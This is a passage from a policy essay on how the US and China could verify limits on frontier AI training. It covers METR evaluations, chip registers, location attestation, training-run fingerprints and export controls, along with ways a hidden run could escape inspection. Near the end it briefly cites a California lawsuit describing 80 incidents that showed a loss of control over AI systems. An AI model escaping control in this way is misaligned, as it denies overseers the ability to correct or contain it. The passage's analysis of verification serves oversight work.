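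An earlier METR review, conducted at Anthropic's invitation, shows both what such access can reveal and what it leaves out. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Much of the explanation was missing, so readers could not check why development had sped up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing what drove the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

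On 30 November Amodei went further, saying Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to raise its safety standards. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Hours later Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. By December two American companies had admitted evaluators and one had delayed a training run. No company had bound itself to a common pace, and none of the evaluators worked inside a Chinese laboratory.

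Chinese officials have little reason to trust METR either, since it is an American organisation that works with the permission of American companies. They would want their own inspectors, and a company that hides its model architecture from METR will not show it to Chinese inspectors.

### How inspectors could check a limit

If the two governments agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, each would want to know where the other's chips were, whether they were in use, and what they were computing. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) says that governments can constrain the development of leading AI systems in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Whether they can do so today depends on the method.

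Inspection could begin with counting chips. Manufacturers could enter each chip's serial number in a shared register, and inspectors could visit the declared buildings, read a random sample and look for missing chips. This would show the most computing each country could do, but it would also expose which companies and ministries, including the armed forces, held the chips. A register of new chips would need little new technology, but the millions already sold would be harder to register. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. If a tenth of those 140,000 were as fast as an H100, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. China also makes its own chips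 and could leave some off the register.

Large data centres are easy to find. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Satellite images show the buildings, cooling units and substations. Epoch AI, a research institute, already estimates the size of American sites from these images and from building permits. This method can be used now and exposes little, because states already photograph one another. But it can't distinguish training from ordinary customer use, and it misses small sites. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow without registration draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three electric cars charging at home.

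Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes records that would let inspectors check what chips have computed, and it is still the starting point for much of this research. During training, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. The company keeps a log of the whole run. Inspectors later pick chips at random, and the company has to show which logged run each fingerprint belongs to. The inspectors then repeat a small part of that run and check that it gives nearly the same result.

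Random sampling means inspectors need to check only a small number of chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in an unlogged run, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When 1 per cent of the chips took part, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including one, whether the country has 30,000 chips or three million. Sampling only works for chips that inspectors know about. Repeating part of a run also exposes the company's code and data, unless it is done on a sealed computer that both sides trust. No two rival states have yet built such a computer, and nobody has tried the full scheme between adversaries.

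A chip could also report its own location. A trusted server would send it a coded message and time the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software for locating its chips. More ambitious designs would prevent a chip from joining a training run above an agreed size. Those designs are years away because they need new hardware that can resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

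Engineers alone can't make governments trust these devices. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia and asked whether its H20 chip contained a back door, after American lawmakers had proposed mandatory location tracking. A chip that reports its location to Washington helps the United States enforce its own rules. For both governments to rely on it, both must be able to examine its design and read its reports.

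Some researchers prefer equipment outside the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe taps that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. Training a model moves data between chips in different patterns than using it to answer customers does. Outside equipment can be simpler to inspect, but a tap that recorded all traffic would also capture the company's secrets, so it would have to keep its records encrypted and release only a verdict.

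Human inspectors reveal the most about compliance because they can follow up whatever looks odd, such as a building with more cables than its declared work requires. For the same reason, they also expose the most secrets. Coe and Vaynman's point about arms control, that inspections thorough enough to verify compliance can also reveal too much about a state's military, applies fully here because a data centre may train military and commercial systems in the same halls. Arms inspectors have long used a partial solution, in which the host covers sensitive equipment and proves by other means that it is not banned. The work at Anthropic and OpenAI gives companies some practice at deciding what to cover.

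Whistleblowers can report an undeclared site. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies, The Hill reported. A California law that took effect in January 2026 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. It does not cover an engineer who tells a foreign inspector about a secret military project. Any state would probably treat that person as a spy, so a treaty would have to provide that protection. The most important informant may be one who leaves the country, as in the Soviet biological weapons program.

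Baker and colleagues group these tools into six layers: features inside chips, two kinds of attached device and three methods that rely on people. They think states could eventually use the tools to verify limits on computing that involves thousands of advanced chips, and that the layers are largely independent. If three independent methods each had an even chance of catching a secret run, together they would catch it about 88 per cent of the time. But methods that watch known chips would all miss a run on hidden ones, so the real figure would be lower. Baker and colleagues also warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. In October 2026, josefely was still explaining the options to general readers in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* and acknowledged that few people outside the field had read the research.

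The AI cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose would require less inspection. Its member states and companies would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware, without limiting AI itself. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to rich markets. The scheme could calm fears about weapons, but it would still allow a laboratory to train a civilian superintelligence.

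### Refusing chips or watching them

American policy on AI chips goes against the 1994 argument that suppliers should give access in return for disclosure. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since tightened and loosened the rules several times.

There is good evidence that denial has worked so far. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that the bans on advanced chips were. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. According to the 1994 program, buyers would learn to make what suppliers refused to sell, but making advanced chips has proved much harder than making machine tools.

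Amodei also sees denying China chips as a way to make restraint possible. He wrote that pacing would let American companies do vital safety work without giving up the country's lead, and according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed limits on chips and chipmaking equipment alongside pacing. The American lead should last longer if China has fewer chips. In November, Amodei (2026) again asked Washington in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz names three bills he supports for this purpose, including the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to be traceable.

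There is also good evidence that denying China chips leads to evasion. Besides the smuggling, Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in data centres abroad. Evasion harms verification as well as the embargo, because smuggled chips pass through front companies set up to hide them, whereas chips that Nvidia sells openly have known owners. If the two governments ever agreed to count chips, China would have to declare chips acquired in violation of American law, and their owners would fear prosecution or confiscation.

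Denying exports can also provoke retaliation. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmaking equipment and many weapons need, days after Washington had extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. After Trump and Xi met later that month, both sides suspended these measures for a year. The episode can be used to argue for or against denial, because the American restrictions gave Washington something to bargain with, but China had something equally painful to withhold.

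Denial has made Beijing suspicious of proposals for restraint. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's September essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A state newspaper would probably have been hostile anyway, but the essay gave it material. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci allows that the arguments for export controls may be sound but objects to putting them first. His recommendation, that both sides talk about what each stands to lose, as the superpowers did in the SALT negotiations, is an appeal to common security.

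Chinese officials would gain nothing by opening their data centres if American officials kept the chip controls however China behaved. Iraq's leaders likewise had little reason to comply with inspectors once Washington had said that sanctions would stay anyway. An offer of chips in exchange for inspection would follow the 1994 idea, and the register, sensors and logs described above would be the means of carrying it out. The nearest thing so far is Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, though his main demand in return was a quarter of the revenue rather than openness.

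The case for denying China the chips is strongest for the next few years, while China can't replace them. That is also when Washington could get the most in return for them. Once Chinese factories can supply the country's needs, the embargo will no longer work, and the United States will no longer be able to trade the chips for concessions.

### Compatible aims, and what happens after a breach

| Question | US–China incident channel | Agency on the IAEA model | UN panel and dialogue | Amodei's three steps |
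|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do members want protection from? | Accidents, and a rival who mistakes them for attacks | Any project that breaks the standards | Nobody in particular | Uncontrolled AI, and authoritarian states that build it first |
| Who must belong? | Two governments | Every state with large data centres | All UN members may take part | American companies, then other democracies, then China if possible |
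| What must they do in ordinary times? | Report incidents | Declare sites and admit inspectors | Discuss the evidence | Host evaluators and keep to a common pace |
| What follows a violation? | Nothing specified | A report to other states | There is nothing to violate | Publicity now, a ban on release if he gets his law |
| Must their aims be compatible? | No | Mostly yes | No | Yes among democracies |

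The 1990s consortium assumed "fundamentally compatible security objectives", in the words of Carnegie Quarterly. Amodei makes the same assumption about democratic countries and their companies. It is plausible for companies whose leaders, like Altman, say they would slow down if the others did. But these companies still compete for customers and investors, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public when it announced its delay.

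Amodei does not make this assumption about China. He proposes cooperative security among friendly countries and denial towards China, while also asking China to negotiate. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that only the friendly countries get reassurance. James Shear, who wrote on global institutions for the 1994 volume, thought a credible assurance of fairness would do more than anything else to win members over.

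Most of these proposals include few measures for responding to a breach. The petition's signatories asked for tools to slow development but did not discuss who would use them against whom. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) predicts that voluntary pledges will lead to binding rules and then to an international enforcement body, but does not explain what that body could do to the United States or China. Amodei would let an American regulator ban the release of a dangerous model. The ban would cover American companies, but it would not stop them from using such a model internally unless the law covered internal use too.

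Mowshowitz doubts that even domestic disclosure constrains companies. He claims that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its real decisions, and he expects less scrupulous companies to produce reports that reveal nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on what companies decide to build.

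*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop the related work and tell the other developers, who would then stop theirs too. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. Nobody is punished, and a company that reports a problem does not fall behind for doing so. This fits the program's view that most breaches come from difficulty rather than bad faith. The scheme does not protect against a company that hides a failed test or reports a false alarm to slow its competitors.

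Within one country, disclosure can lead to enforcement. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court will decide whether he is right and can enforce its judgment. If inspectors found a hidden training run in Texas or Inner Mongolia, the other country's government could take the evidence to the UN Security Council, but the accused country could veto any enforcement.
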